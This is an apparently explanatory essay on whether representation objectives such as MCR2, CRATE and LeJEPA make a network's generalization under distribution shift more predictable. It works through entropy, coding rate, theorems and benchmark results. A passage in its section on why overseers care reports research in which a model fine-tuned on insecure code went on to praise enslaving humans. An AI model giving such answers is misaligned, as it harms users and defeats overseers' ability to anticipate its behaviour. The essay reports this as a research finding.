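# Does training on an explicit representation objective make generalization more predictable?

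## Representation objectives, distribution shift and what it means to predict generalization

A neural network turns each input into a vector of numbers, called a representation or embedding, before it makes a prediction. For example, the main body of a network might turn a photograph's roughly 150,000 pixel values into 768 numbers, which a small final layer uses to predict a label. If the vectors had only two numbers each, two photographs of sheep might be at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) and a photograph of a lorry at (−0.7, 0.6). The final layer could then separate sheep from lorries with a straight line. The label it gives an unfamiliar photograph depends on where that photograph's vector falls.

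Most developers train a network on its outputs and accept whatever internal representation produces good ones. Some researchers instead use an explicit representation objective, which is a training target given by a formula about the representation itself. For instance, the formula might require the representation vectors to spread out equally in every direction. Part of the appeal is that a network trained to meet a known internal specification might behave more predictably when the data change. Testing this requires a few quantities from information theory and clearer definitions of a change in the data and of predictable behavior.

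### Loss, entropy, divergence and mutual information

Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). If it gave probability 1/2 to the token that in fact came next, its loss at that point is −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit. Had it given 1/8, the loss would be 3 bits. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.)

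Entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits. A label drawn from 1,024 equally common categories carries 10 bits, while the image it describes may contain thousands. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) used this contrast to argue against modelling every pixel.

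The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra loss, on average, from relying on probabilities q when the true ones are p:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Suppose half of a collection of photographs show sheep and half show goats, and nine in ten sheep stand on grass while nine in ten goats stand on rock. The probabilities of sheep and goat are (0.5, 0.5) before we look at a photograph and (0.9, 0.1) after we see only that it contains grass. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the later probabilities from the earlier ones is 0.53 bits. The divergence of the earlier probabilities from the later ones is 0.74 bits, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense, which would be the same in both directions.

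Averaged over backgrounds, that 0.53 is also the mutual information between background and animal, I(X;Y), which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. It would be 1 bit if the background always matched the animal and 0 if the two were unrelated. The background here is a spurious feature, a property that goes with the label in training but may not elsewhere. A classifier that used only the background would be right 90% of the time on this collection.

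### Losses on outputs and objectives on representations

For a text of T tokens, the next-token loss is the average of the single-token losses above:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. On average this equals the entropy of the text plus the KL divergence between the true next-token probabilities and the model's, so even a perfect model cannot push it below the entropy. No internal vector appears anywhere in the formula.

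Contrastive training comes closer to the representation. In the loss that van den Oord and colleagues named InfoNCE, the network receives a context c and N candidates, one of which really belongs with c (another part of the same recording, or another crop of the same picture). It gives each candidate a positive score f, computed from the two embeddings, and the loss is

$$L_N = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{f(x^{+},c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(x_j,c)}\right]$$

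where x⁺ is the match. With four candidates scoring 9, 1, 1 and 1, the match gets 9/12 of the total and the loss is 0.42 bits. The same paper contains a proof that I(x;c) ≥ log N − L_N, so an average loss of 0.42 bits with four candidates implies that context and match share at least 1.58 bits. Even so, the formula only compares pairs. It contains no target for the shape of the whole cloud of vectors.

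An objective on the representation can directly constrain how the vectors are arranged. Suppose each photograph is represented by a vector of two numbers, the vectors have mean zero, and the objective penalizes any departure from a variance of 1 in each coordinate and any covariance between the coordinates. Four photographs at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) give a penalty of zero. If two are at (1, 1) and the other two at (−1, −1), the covariance rises to 1, which increases the penalty. The penalty can be computed from the vectors alone, without labels or next tokens. But it stays at zero if a sheep at one corner is swapped with a lorry at another, so published methods add something that ties the vectors to content. MCR2, whose objective is built on an estimate of the bits needed to store the vectors, uses class labels, and LeJEPA, which pushes embeddings towards a bell-shaped cloud,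 uses agreement between several views of one image.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A data distribution describes which inputs occur, how often, and with which labels. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data a model receives later. Researchers call the later data out-of-distribution (OOD). *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets from real applications, describes data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, cameras or regions, each with its share of the total.

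Sometimes a distribution shift changes only the proportions of groups that were already in the training data. In one *WILDS* dataset, the task is to classify land use in satellite images, and a model was 55.3% accurate in the Americas and 32.8% accurate in Africa, although its training data covered both. If 90% of a user's images came from Africa and the rest from the Americas, overall accuracy would be about 35%. Anyone who knows the accuracy for each group can calculate this in advance. That calculation isn't possible when the test data come from a domain absent from training, as when a tumour detector trained on slides from some hospitals is used on slides from another, because there is no past accuracy figure for the new hospital. Koh and colleagues note that the two cases aren't sharply separated, since a domain may appear in training but very rarely, and that nobody can expect a model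 to cope with arbitrary shifts.

In an adversarial change, someone alters an input, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the model err. The worst case within some limit on the alteration matters much more than how often such inputs occur. Some researchers seek certificates, which are proofs that no alteration within the limit changes the model's output.

A model is robust to a distribution shift if it still performs well under that shift, but robustness to one shift is weak evidence of robustness to another. Koh and colleagues cite earlier findings that some models withstand corrupted images but not a change of dataset, and that one training method improved performance on a standard vision dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite imagery.

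### What "predictable" can mean

Predictability is how well people can forecast a model's performance under distribution shift, whereas robustness is how good that performance is. Researchers use "predictability" to mean at least three different things.

One meaning of predicting generalization is forecasting, or estimating performance under shift from something measured earlier. *ODP-Bench* (2025) sets out a version of this task in which the forecaster has a trained model, labelled data that resemble the training data and unlabelled data from the new setting, and must estimate the model's performance there or at least compute a score that correlates with it. A common rule of thumb, "accuracy on the line", is that models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy, along a nearly straight line. The rule has exceptions. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) tests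 shifts in how often each label occurs within each data source. In its experiments, accuracy on the worst-served group varied considerably between runs that looked alike in training, but the size of the shift predicted it well.

*STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) ranks models by how well they are expected to generalize, without using any data from the new setting. It compares how much a model's outputs differ between two images that share an identity, such as consecutive chest X-rays of one patient, and between two random images. The score is one minus the average squared difference for same-identity pairs divided by that for random pairs, so averages of 0.02 and 0.10 give a score of 0.8. Across 44 chest X-ray models, the ranking by this score agreed closely with the ranking by performance on three outside datasets (rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). For 27 image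 classifiers tested on ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds, the correlation was 0.98. On a fourth X-ray dataset with a single disease label, it was only 0.31, but rose to 0.66 when the score covered only that disease. On the first three X-ray datasets, performance on the training hospital's data predicted the ranking about as well as the score did. These correlations also measure only how well the score ranks models, not how well it predicts each model's actual performance.

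In their results, every model fully trained on disease labels scored higher than every model that added a classifier to a frozen self-supervised or image–text network. But the two groups differed in both training objective and whether the network was frozen, so we can't attribute the gap to the objective alone.

Consistency across training runs is a separate question. Each run involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples, which are set by a number called the seed. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test data, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The copies were also tested on sentence pairs with the subject and object exchanged, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the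 lawyer visited the doctor", where the second does not follow from the first. On these pairs, scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

Other measurements show more agreement between seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, computed the KL divergence per token between language models that differed only in seed. They found that larger models became more similar again late in training, while smaller ones never did. The four small language models in *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) shared much of their large-scale internal organization. Neither result rules out disagreement like that among the BERT copies, which also agreed on most familiar examples. The seed also affects robustness to adversarial changes. According to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), seeds with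 good certificates on one test set of handwritten digits kept their advantage on a second, but for images of frost on Mars the correlation between test sets fell as low as 31%.

The hardest thing to predict is which features a model will use. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules gave identical answers on the training data: "equally many opening and closing brackets" and "properly nested brackets". All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On strings such as "())(", where the rules disagree, some models followed the counting rule, some followed the nesting rule, and a few looked only at the first symbol. In most cases, the researchers could predict which models would apply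 the nesting rule by inspecting their attention (the weights with which a transformer draws on earlier tokens) on familiar strings alone. But when they switched off the components whose attention predicted the nesting rule, they found that some of these components had been suppressing it. An internal pattern can therefore predict a behaviour without causing it. The method also requires a trained model, whereas someone choosing a training objective would like to know the features before training starts.

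None of these achievements implies good performance. For example, because we know that the classifier looks only at the background, we can calculate that it scores 90% on the original sheep and goats, 50% where background and animal are unrelated, and 10% where the pairing is reversed.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found the same separation in trained language models. They trained small models, with 80 seeds per setting, to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a shortcut based on word order. When the rest of the training text contained few of the sentence structures that favour the grammatical rule, accuracy on test sentences that distinguish the rule from the shortcut was near 0%, so generalization was predictable but poor. When 90% of the sentences had those structures, three-layer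 models clustered around 70%, while most six-layer models scored 100% but some scored 0%. The larger models are usually the better choice, but a developer who trains just one cannot know in advance whether it will succeed or fail. The training loss may not reveal the difference either. In a companion experiment with the Qwen2.5 language models, the distribution of losses across 80 runs had a single smooth peak, while performance on multiple-choice questions split into two groups.

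### Why developers and overseers care

Developers test a model on the data they have, then release it into settings they have not seen. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), how general-purpose models acquire their behavior is "often difficult to predict, even for developers", and benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict risk in use.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as praise for enslaving humans, to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code; the original model gave none. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict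 this result. The effect also depends on details that few people would think to check. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of well-behaved examples seemed to remove the misalignment at once, but differences in response length explained most of the apparent improvement.

Some evidence suggests that internal measurements could help predict generalization. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on the test questions, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Li and colleagues would like AI models to come with engineering tolerances, as other instruments do, that state the conditions under which they may fail. Developers can also train for predictability directly. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), fine-tuning a small language model made forecasts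 of its rare failures more accurate for all ten seeds, including when the mix of prompts changed, though the training data already contained samples of the changed mix.

### From the stated objective to behaviour

Designers state a quantity that defines a good representation. Training uses an estimate of that quantity and produces a representation, which the model then uses to make predictions under distribution shift, such as in a new hospital. An argument that the stated quantity leads to the expected behaviour has to justify the link between each stage and the next.

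Estimates of mutual information can be far from the true value. The InfoNCE bound cannot exceed log N, where N is the number of candidates, so with 1,024 candidates it is at most 10 bits, however much information the two inputs share. The true value for natural images is likely to be larger, as *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) points out. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) found that existing bounds of this type had either high bias or high variance when mutual information was large.

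A more accurate estimate of mutual information does not necessarily produce a better representation. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) corrected InfoNCE so that it measured mutual information accurately, but performance on later tasks did not improve. In some experiments in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019), tighter bounds gave worse representations. Part of the reason is that any reversible transformation of the vectors leaves mutual information unchanged, so a tidy representation and a tangled one can have the same value. This objection applies less to objectives based on variance or shape, because they do restrict the geometry.

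Those formulas have their own difficulty at the last step, from representation to predictions. Suppose two networks both place their vectors exactly at the four corners, but the first coordinate represents the animal in one network and the background in the other. The penalty is zero for both, yet their predictions differ as soon as the sheep move onto rock.

### Three answers in dispute

Those who answer yes hold that a well-chosen objective removes guesswork. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) prove, under stated conditions, that one particular distribution of embeddings minimizes prediction error when the later tasks are unknown. They also report that their training loss closely tracks the accuracy of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the frozen representation. The loss can therefore be used to forecast accuracy, but they showed this on ImageNet, the same dataset the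 network trained on, so the result does not cover distribution shift. McCoy and colleagues offer some indirect support. They suspect that reducing variation between runs will require models with stronger built-in preferences among the solutions that fit the data, and a representation objective is one way to add such a preference.

The argument that a representation objective does not make generalization more predictable rests on underspecification, meaning that many settings of the weights reach an equally low loss. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that such solutions can compute their answers in different ways and so generalize differently, and they look to the structure of the training data to explain which one emerges. Their argument is about training in general. Applied to representation objectives, it implies that an objective can shrink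 the set of solutions and still allow both the network that relies on the animal and the one that relies on the grass.

Others think the contrast between explicit representation objectives and ordinary losses is overstated, because ordinary losses already shape the representation. *Improving Transformation Invariance in Contrastive Representation Learning* (2020) explains that a low InfoNCE loss requires the embedding of each input to be tightly concentrated and the embeddings of all inputs together to be well spread out. Explicit objectives impose nearly the same requirements directly. If this view is right, an experiment that compares an explicit objective with a contrastive one is comparing two versions of much the same requirement, and any difference in how the models behave under shift may be due more to their data, size and length of training.

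## The case for coding rate reduction

The computer scientist Yi Ma and collaborators, many of them at the University of California, Berkeley, have made the most fully developed case for specifying a representation in advance. They propose to write a formula for what makes a representation good, then derive a network that produces such a representation. They hope that a network with a known purpose for every layer will be easier to explain and will come with guarantees about its performance.

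### Choosing the representation first

Chan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *ReduNet*, object that developers design networks by trial and error and then struggle to explain them or guarantee that they are robust. Chan and colleagues start from the data, asking "What exactly do we try to learn from and about the data?" Most theorists instead study the finished network and try to explain why it fits its training data.

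Classifiers are usually trained to predict labels with cross-entropy, which works like the next-token loss but with class labels in place of tokens. Chan and colleagues point out that a large network can fit even random labels this way, so a low loss doesn't prove that the network has found any structure in the images. Cross-entropy also doesn't reward the network for keeping information that the label doesn't require. They cite earlier experiments that found "neural collapse", in which all the training examples of a class end up at almost the same vector. A collapsed network would give a shorn sheep and a woolly one almost the same vector, which is unhelpful if a later task depends on the difference.

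Chan and colleagues base their alternative on the assumption that images of one class vary in far fewer ways than they have pixel values. They cite estimates of at most 15 independent ways to vary for the handwritten digits in MNIST, 35 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and about 40 for ImageNet. If so, each class occupies a thin, curved surface in the space of all possible images, and the network should flatten these surfaces and move them apart.

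Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations*, turn this into three requirements. Vectors from one class should share a low-dimensional subspace, a flat region through the origin such as a line or a plane. Vectors from different classes should lie in uncorrelated subspaces. Each class should spread out as much as possible within its subspace, so that the vectors preserve differences between individual sheep.

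The wider programme aims for parsimony and consistency. Parsimony means that the representation is compact and simply structured. Consistency means that a second network, the decoder, can at least approximately rebuild the input from it. In the longer version of *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) argue that rebuilding the input may be the only way to check that a general-purpose representation has kept enough information.

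### The coding rate and the MCR2 objective

The coding rate estimates how many bits per vector it takes to store a set of vectors with an error of about ε. For m vectors of d numbers each, arranged as the columns of a matrix Z, it is

$$R(Z)=\tfrac12\log_2\det\!\Big(I+\frac{d}{m\varepsilon^2}ZZ^\top\Big)=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{d\,s_i}{\varepsilon^2}\Big)$$

where I is the identity matrix and sᵢ is the average squared length of the vectors along the i-th of their d principal directions. A direction in which the vectors have no extent costs nothing, and every direction they use adds bits. Geometrically, the rate measures how many balls of radius ε would fit into the region that the vectors occupy, on a logarithmic scale.

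The coding rate can be computed from a finite sample and, unlike mutual information, stays well defined when continuous vectors lie exactly on a line or a plane. But its formula fits only vectors that have a roughly Gaussian distribution or lie near a subspace, and even for Gaussian data it is approximate. *A Simple but Accurate Approximation for Multivariate Gaussian Rate-Distortion Function* (2025) proposes a closer approximation and builds a variant of ReduNet on it.

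Maximal coding rate reduction, or MCR2, compares the rate of the whole set with the rates of its classes. If class k has m_k vectors Z_k, the objective is to maximize

$$\Delta R = R(Z)-\sum_{k}\frac{m_k}{m}\,R(Z_k)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to store a vector when its class is unknown. The sum is the average number needed when the class is known, using a code made for that class. Their difference is the number of bits that knowing the class saves, much like the mutual information between vector and class. The difference is large when the vectors as a whole fill a lot of space but each class fills little. Making every vector longer would also increase it, so Yu, Chan and colleagues fix the vectors' overall scale.

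Take two photographs of sheep and two of lorries, each represented by two numbers, and let ε² be 0.5. Suppose the sheep are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the lorries at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Then d/(mε²) = 2/(4 × 0.5) = 1 and ZZᵀ has 2 in both diagonal places, so the determinant is 3 × 3 = 9 and R(Z) is ½ log₂ 9 = 1.58 bits. For either class alone the factor is 2 and only one diagonal place is filled, so the determinant is 5 and the rate is 1.16 bits. The objective is the difference, 0.42 bits. If the lorries' line turns towards the sheep's, the objective falls:

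| Position of the two classes | Rate of all vectors | Average rate within classes | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular lines | 1.58 | 1.16 | 0.42 |
| Lines 45° apart | 1.40 | 1.16 | 0.24 |
| The same line | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0 |

We need more dimensions to show the effect of requiring each class to spread out. If each vector has four numbers, with the two sheep along the first and second axes and the two lorries along the third and fourth, the objective is 0.85 bits. If both sheep move to one point on the first axis and both lorries to one point on the third, as in neural collapse, the classes are still perpendicular but the objective drops to 0.74 bits. MCR2 therefore rewards preserving variation within a class, whereas cross-entropy neither rewards nor penalises it.

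Yu, Chan and colleagues tested whether this makes training less dependent on labels. They trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with MCR2 and with cross-entropy, after randomly replacing some of the labels. With 10% of labels corrupted, MCR2 reached 91.2% accuracy and cross-entropy 90.9%. With half corrupted, MCR2 reached 84.3% and cross-entropy 60.4%. This is a large gain in robustness to bad labels, but the researchers leave open why it happens, and they tested on photographs from the same source as the training ones.

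The method can also work without labels, by treating 50 altered copies of one photograph as a class. With these classes, maximizing the formula directly sorted 57.0% of CIFAR-10 images into the right groups. When the researchers rescaled the first term so that the vectors contracted before they expanded, this rose to 68.4%, better than the earlier methods they compared.

### What the theorems establish

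Yu, Chan and colleagues proved what the best arrangement looks like when each class has a limit on its number of dimensions. If the representation has room for all the classes and ε is small enough, the classes lie in mutually orthogonal (perpendicular) subspaces, and each class uses every dimension it is allowed. The spread within a class is equal in all directions except possibly one.

Training by gradient ascent, however, takes small steps in the steepest upward direction and might stop at a lower peak where the theorem doesn't apply. *A Global Geometric Analysis of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this for a version of MCR2 that penalizes long vectors instead of fixing their scale. It proves that, if the penalty is not too strong, the classes lie in orthogonal subspaces at every local maximum, not just the highest. Every other point where the slope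 is zero is a strict saddle, meaning that the surface curves upwards in at least one direction. Gradient ascent almost surely avoids such points when it starts at random.

In one check, gradient ascent arranged 200 vectors of 100 numbers each, divided into four classes. The classes ended up in orthogonal subspaces of 24, 23, 27 and 26 dimensions, which add up to 100, and the spread within each matched the formula. The theorem permits many other ways of dividing the dimensions, so it predicts the kind of arrangement training reaches but not how many dimensions each class gets.

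The global maximum isn't always desirable either. When classes differ in size, it gives the smallest classes as many dimensions as they can use, and the largest may get none. With 5,000 sheep, 200 goats and vectors of 128 numbers, the goats would get all 128 dimensions and every sheep would be mapped to the zero vector. Wang and colleagues note that a local maximum that divides the dimensions more evenly may be more useful, and their gradient ascent found such maxima in practice.

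All of these results assume the vectors can move independently. In a real network, every vector depends on the same weights, so a change that improves one may worsen another. Wang and colleagues argue that very large networks are flexible enough that this matters little. When they trained small networks on up to 2,500 MNIST digits, the objective matched the theoretical maximum to two decimal places.

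Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Local Geometric Analysis of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction via Error Bounds* that once gradient ascent is close to a maximum, the remaining gap shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step. They state that this result doesn't automatically carry over to a network's weights. One sufficient condition requires at least as many weights as there are numbers in all the training vectors combined. For 50,000 images with 128 numbers each, that is 6.4 million weights, and even with that many the condition may not hold.

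### ReduNet: a layer for each step uphill

A developer could use MCR2 as an ordinary training loss for any network. Chan and colleagues went further and built the network out of the optimization itself. Gradient ascent takes a set of vectors, changes them slightly and repeats. A deep network also takes a set of vectors, changes them and passes them to the next layer. In ReduNet, each layer is therefore one step of gradient ascent on the coding rate reduction. For a vector z from class k the step is, up to approximation,

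$$z \;\rightarrow\; z+\eta\,\alpha\Big[(I+\alpha ZZ^\top)^{-1}-(I+\alpha_k Z_kZ_k^\top)^{-1}\Big]z$$

where η is the step size, α = d/(mε²) and α_k = d/(m_kε²). The first matrix pushes the vector outwards, most strongly in directions that the set as a whole hardly uses. The second pulls it back, mostly in directions that its own class doesn't use.

When the sheep and lorries lie on lines 45° apart, one step of size 1 moves the sheep at (1, 0) to about (1.09, −0.14) and the lorry at (0.71, 0.71) to about (0.67, 0.87). The angle between the lines grows to 60°, and after the vectors are rescaled to length 1, the objective is 0.34 bits, up from 0.24. Further layers would bring the lines closer to perpendicular.

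Both matrices depend only on the training vectors that reach the layer, so Chan and colleagues can calculate all the weights in a single pass from the first layer to the last. They don't need backpropagation, the usual method of adjusting weights by tracing errors backwards through a network. Familiar components also appear without anyone choosing them. For example, if a shifted image must keep its class, the matrices become convolutions, the sliding filters used in standard image networks. *Deep Networks from the Principle of Rate Reduction* (2020), an earlier account of this work, ends with the hope that such networks could scale to real problems "with better performance guarantees".

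ReduNet itself didn't scale. Each step needs matrix inverses, which take a lot of computation for large sets of vectors, and Yu, Buchanan and colleagues acknowledge that the method could be verified only on small datasets. Each step also uses the class of each vector, which has to be estimated for a new photograph.

### CRATE: attention as compression, then sparsification

CRATE applies the same idea to transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch, or token, by its own vector. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues want the token vectors to lie near a collection of K subspaces. In place of class labels, their objective uses matrices U₁ to U_K, whose columns describe these subspaces and which the network learns from data:

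$$\max_Z\; R(Z)-\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(U_k^\top Z)-\lambda\|Z\|_0$$

This is sparse rate reduction. The first term keeps the tokens spread out overall. The middle term projects them onto each subspace and adds up the coding rates there, so lowering it compresses the tokens towards the subspaces. The last term counts the non-zero numbers in Z, weighted by λ. The objective includes this count because the coding rates stay the same if all the vectors and subspaces rotate together. If the perpendicular sheep and lorry vectors rotated by 45°, the rate reduction would still be 0.42 bits, but every vector would have two non-zero numbers instead of one. A sparse representation is easier to store and perhaps to read.

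A CRATE layer improves this objective in two stages, each of which resembles half of a standard transformer layer.

The compression stage lowers the middle term by gradient descent. The exact gradient contains K matrix inverses, so the researchers replace each with a first-order approximation, the matrix version of writing 1/(1 + x) as 1 − x. That is accurate when x is small (for x = 0.1 it gives 0.90 instead of 0.91) but not when x is large. What remains includes the products of every token with every other token within a subspace, which measure how similar the tokens are. The researchers then pass these products through a softmax, a function that turns them into positive weights adding up to 1, so that each token draws mainly on tokens like itself. For subspace k the result is

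$$(U_k^\top Z)\;\mathrm{softmax}\big((U_k^\top Z)^\top(U_k^\top Z)\big)$$

This is almost exactly the attention operation of a transformer, with one attention head for each subspace. A standard head computes queries, keys and values with three separate matrices, while CRATE uses U_k for all three. On this account, attention compresses tokens by replacing them with averages of similar tokens, which reduces the bits needed to store them. Later work has found that the approximate step can instead increase the number of bits.

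The sparsification stage deals with the other two terms. The exact gradient again needs a matrix inverse, so the researchers assume that a nearly orthogonal matrix D, called a dictionary, can express the tokens with few non-zero numbers. Multiplying by such a matrix hardly changes the coding rate, which lets them drop R(Z) and look only for a sparse description. They take one step of a standard algorithm for this, known as ISTA:

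$$Z \;\rightarrow\; \mathrm{ReLU}\big(Z+\eta D^\top(Z-DZ)-\eta\lambda\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If D is the identity matrix and ηλ is 0.1, a token at (0.9, 0.05) becomes (0.8, 0). This stage replaces the multilayer perceptron, which follows attention in a standard transformer and processes each token separately.

The derivation fixes the form of the layers, and backpropagation sets the values of U and D. For image classification, the training loss is ordinary cross-entropy, so sparse rate reduction enters only through the design of the layers. The derivation also ties the matrix that combines the attention heads to U, but the researchers let that matrix vary freely because this made training much faster.

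In the shorter version of the paper, Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) measured compression and sparsity inside a trained CRATE model, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. Both improved from layer to layer in most cases. An untrained model with the same layers did much worse, so the design alone does not produce the effect. To meet the consistency requirement, the longer version also derives a decoder from nearly the same layers, by treating compression as noise removal and running it in reverse.

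### Accuracy and scale

The first CRATE models were nearly as accurate as standard vision transformers of similar size. On ImageNet, CRATE-Base, with 22.8 million weights, reached 70.8% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for a standard vision transformer with 22.1 million weights. Making the models larger helped little at first. CRATE-Large had more than three times as many weights as CRATE-Base and reached 71.3%.

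Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, traced the problem to the sparsification stage and made three changes. In their set-up, the original design reached 68.5%. Making the dictionary four times as wide raised this by 5.3 points, using a second dictionary to convert the sparse description back into token vectors raised it by another 2.0, and adding the stage's input to its output raised it by another 0.7. The new model, CRATE-α, reached 83.2% in its Base version and 85.1% in its Large version when it used smaller image patches and was first trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of labelled images.

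Yang and colleagues maintain that the changes preserve the mathematical interpretation. The changes also make the stage more like the multilayer perceptron it replaced, which has two separate matrices, four times the width and the same kind of connection. So the gains may come as much from standard transformer design as from the objective.

A still larger CRATE-α, trained to match images with captions, identified 72.3% of ImageNet images without any training on ImageNet's labels, although a standard transformer of the same class did better. The gap was wider in language, where a CRATE-α model with 120 million weights had a next-token loss of 3.14 nats, compared with 2.85 for a GPT-2 model with 124 million, though the researchers had stopped the CRATE-α model's training at 55% of the planned length. Others have since used related objectives to derive a transformer made only of attention layers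 and one whose running time grows linearly, according to Wang and colleagues' 2026 paper. The ImageNet scores show that a derived network can be accurate on familiar kinds of images, but they don't measure performance under distribution shift.

### From a known objective to predictable behaviour

Yu, Chan and colleagues believe that their approach can identify "the true causes for meaningful classification" and lead to robust systems "with clear performance guarantees". The argument from the objective to such guarantees has four steps, and some are much better supported than others.

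1. Designers know the objective. This is true by construction, since they wrote it down. That it suits the data is an assumption, which depends on each class really varying in only a few ways.

2. They know what its optimum looks like. For MCR2 this is a theorem, as long as the vectors can move freely. It is not yet a theorem for networks with shared weights, or for the sparse version behind CRATE, which Wang and colleagues still listed as future work in 2026.

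3. Each layer moves the representation towards that optimum. Exact gradient ascent with a small enough step is certain to raise the objective. ReduNet's layers approximate such steps. CRATE's layers rest on several approximations in a row and on weights that a different loss has trained, so for CRATE this is a design goal with some measurements in its favour.

4. People can therefore derive how the network will behave on new data. This is a hope. The theorems describe where the training vectors end up. To predict a diagnosis at a new hospital, someone would also need to know where the network places that hospital's images, and no theorem about the optimum covers this.

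If the fourth step held, it could matter a great deal for AI safety. In an online discussion of CRATE, one participant hoped that such networks might allow formal proofs of safety, or at least of some of the premises on which safety depends. The participant reasoned that a trained CRATE model would itself be an optimization process with a known mathematical target, so people could work out its behaviour from that target instead of searching through billions of unexplained numbers. They also expected sparse, nearly orthogonal features to make the network's internals easier to read.

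The participant also admitted they lacked the expertise to check the theory fully and asked for a second opinion. Another reader found the idea promising but saw few concrete demonstrations of interpretability, and thought a proper test would need a language model with at least 7 billion weights. The largest CRATE language models at the time were tens of times smaller than that, about the size of BERT and the original GPT-2 models.

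## The case for Gaussian embeddings

The theorems about MCR2 describe how training arranges the vectors, but not what each direction represents. Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun propose instead that embeddings should follow a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. With David Klindt, they also proved that, under certain idealized assumptions about how the data is produced, a network must recover the variables that produced the data if its embeddings have this distribution and it gives similar embeddings to related views of the same thing. This proof is the strongest theoretical support so far for the claim that a representation objective makes generalization more predictable.

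### Predicting embeddings without collapse

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns from related inputs called views, such as two crops of a photograph or two frames of a video. The network embeds both views and is trained so that the embedding of one predicts the embedding of the other. Training needs no labels, and because the network doesn't have to reconstruct the pixels, its embeddings can leave out details such as the position of every blade of grass.

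However, the network can also predict perfectly by ignoring its input and mapping every photograph to (0, 0), which researchers call complete collapse. In dimensional collapse, the embeddings vary, but only along a few of the available dimensions. Developers have prevented collapse with methods such as adding non-matching examples or training the network to match a slowly updated copy of itself. Balestriero and LeCun compare this to Whac-A-Mole. Some of these methods still allow degenerate embeddings, and others need careful tuning.

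LeJEPA replaces them with one penalty, called SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularization). For each of B photographs, the network embeds V views, usually two large crops and several small ones. If z_{n,v} is the embedding of view v of photograph n and μ_n is the average embedding of that photograph's large crops, the loss is

$$L=\frac{1-\lambda}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\frac1V\sum_{v=1}^{V}\|\mu_n-z_{n,v}\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\mathrm{SIGReg}\big(z_{1,v},\dots,z_{B,v}\big)$$

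The first part pulls the views of one photograph together. If two large crops of a sheep are at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3), their average is (0.8, 0.2) and each crop contributes a squared distance of 0.02. The second part is computed over all the photographs together and grows when their embeddings don't form the required cloud. The number λ sets the balance between the two parts, and Balestriero and LeCun recommend starting at 0.05.

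They used this loss to train about 50 networks from eight architecture families on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Linear probes on the trained networks were between 91.5% and 95% accurate, so the method doesn't depend on one carefully chosen design.

### How SIGReg tests for a Gaussian

In an isotropic Gaussian, the coordinates are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so the distribution is the same in every direction.

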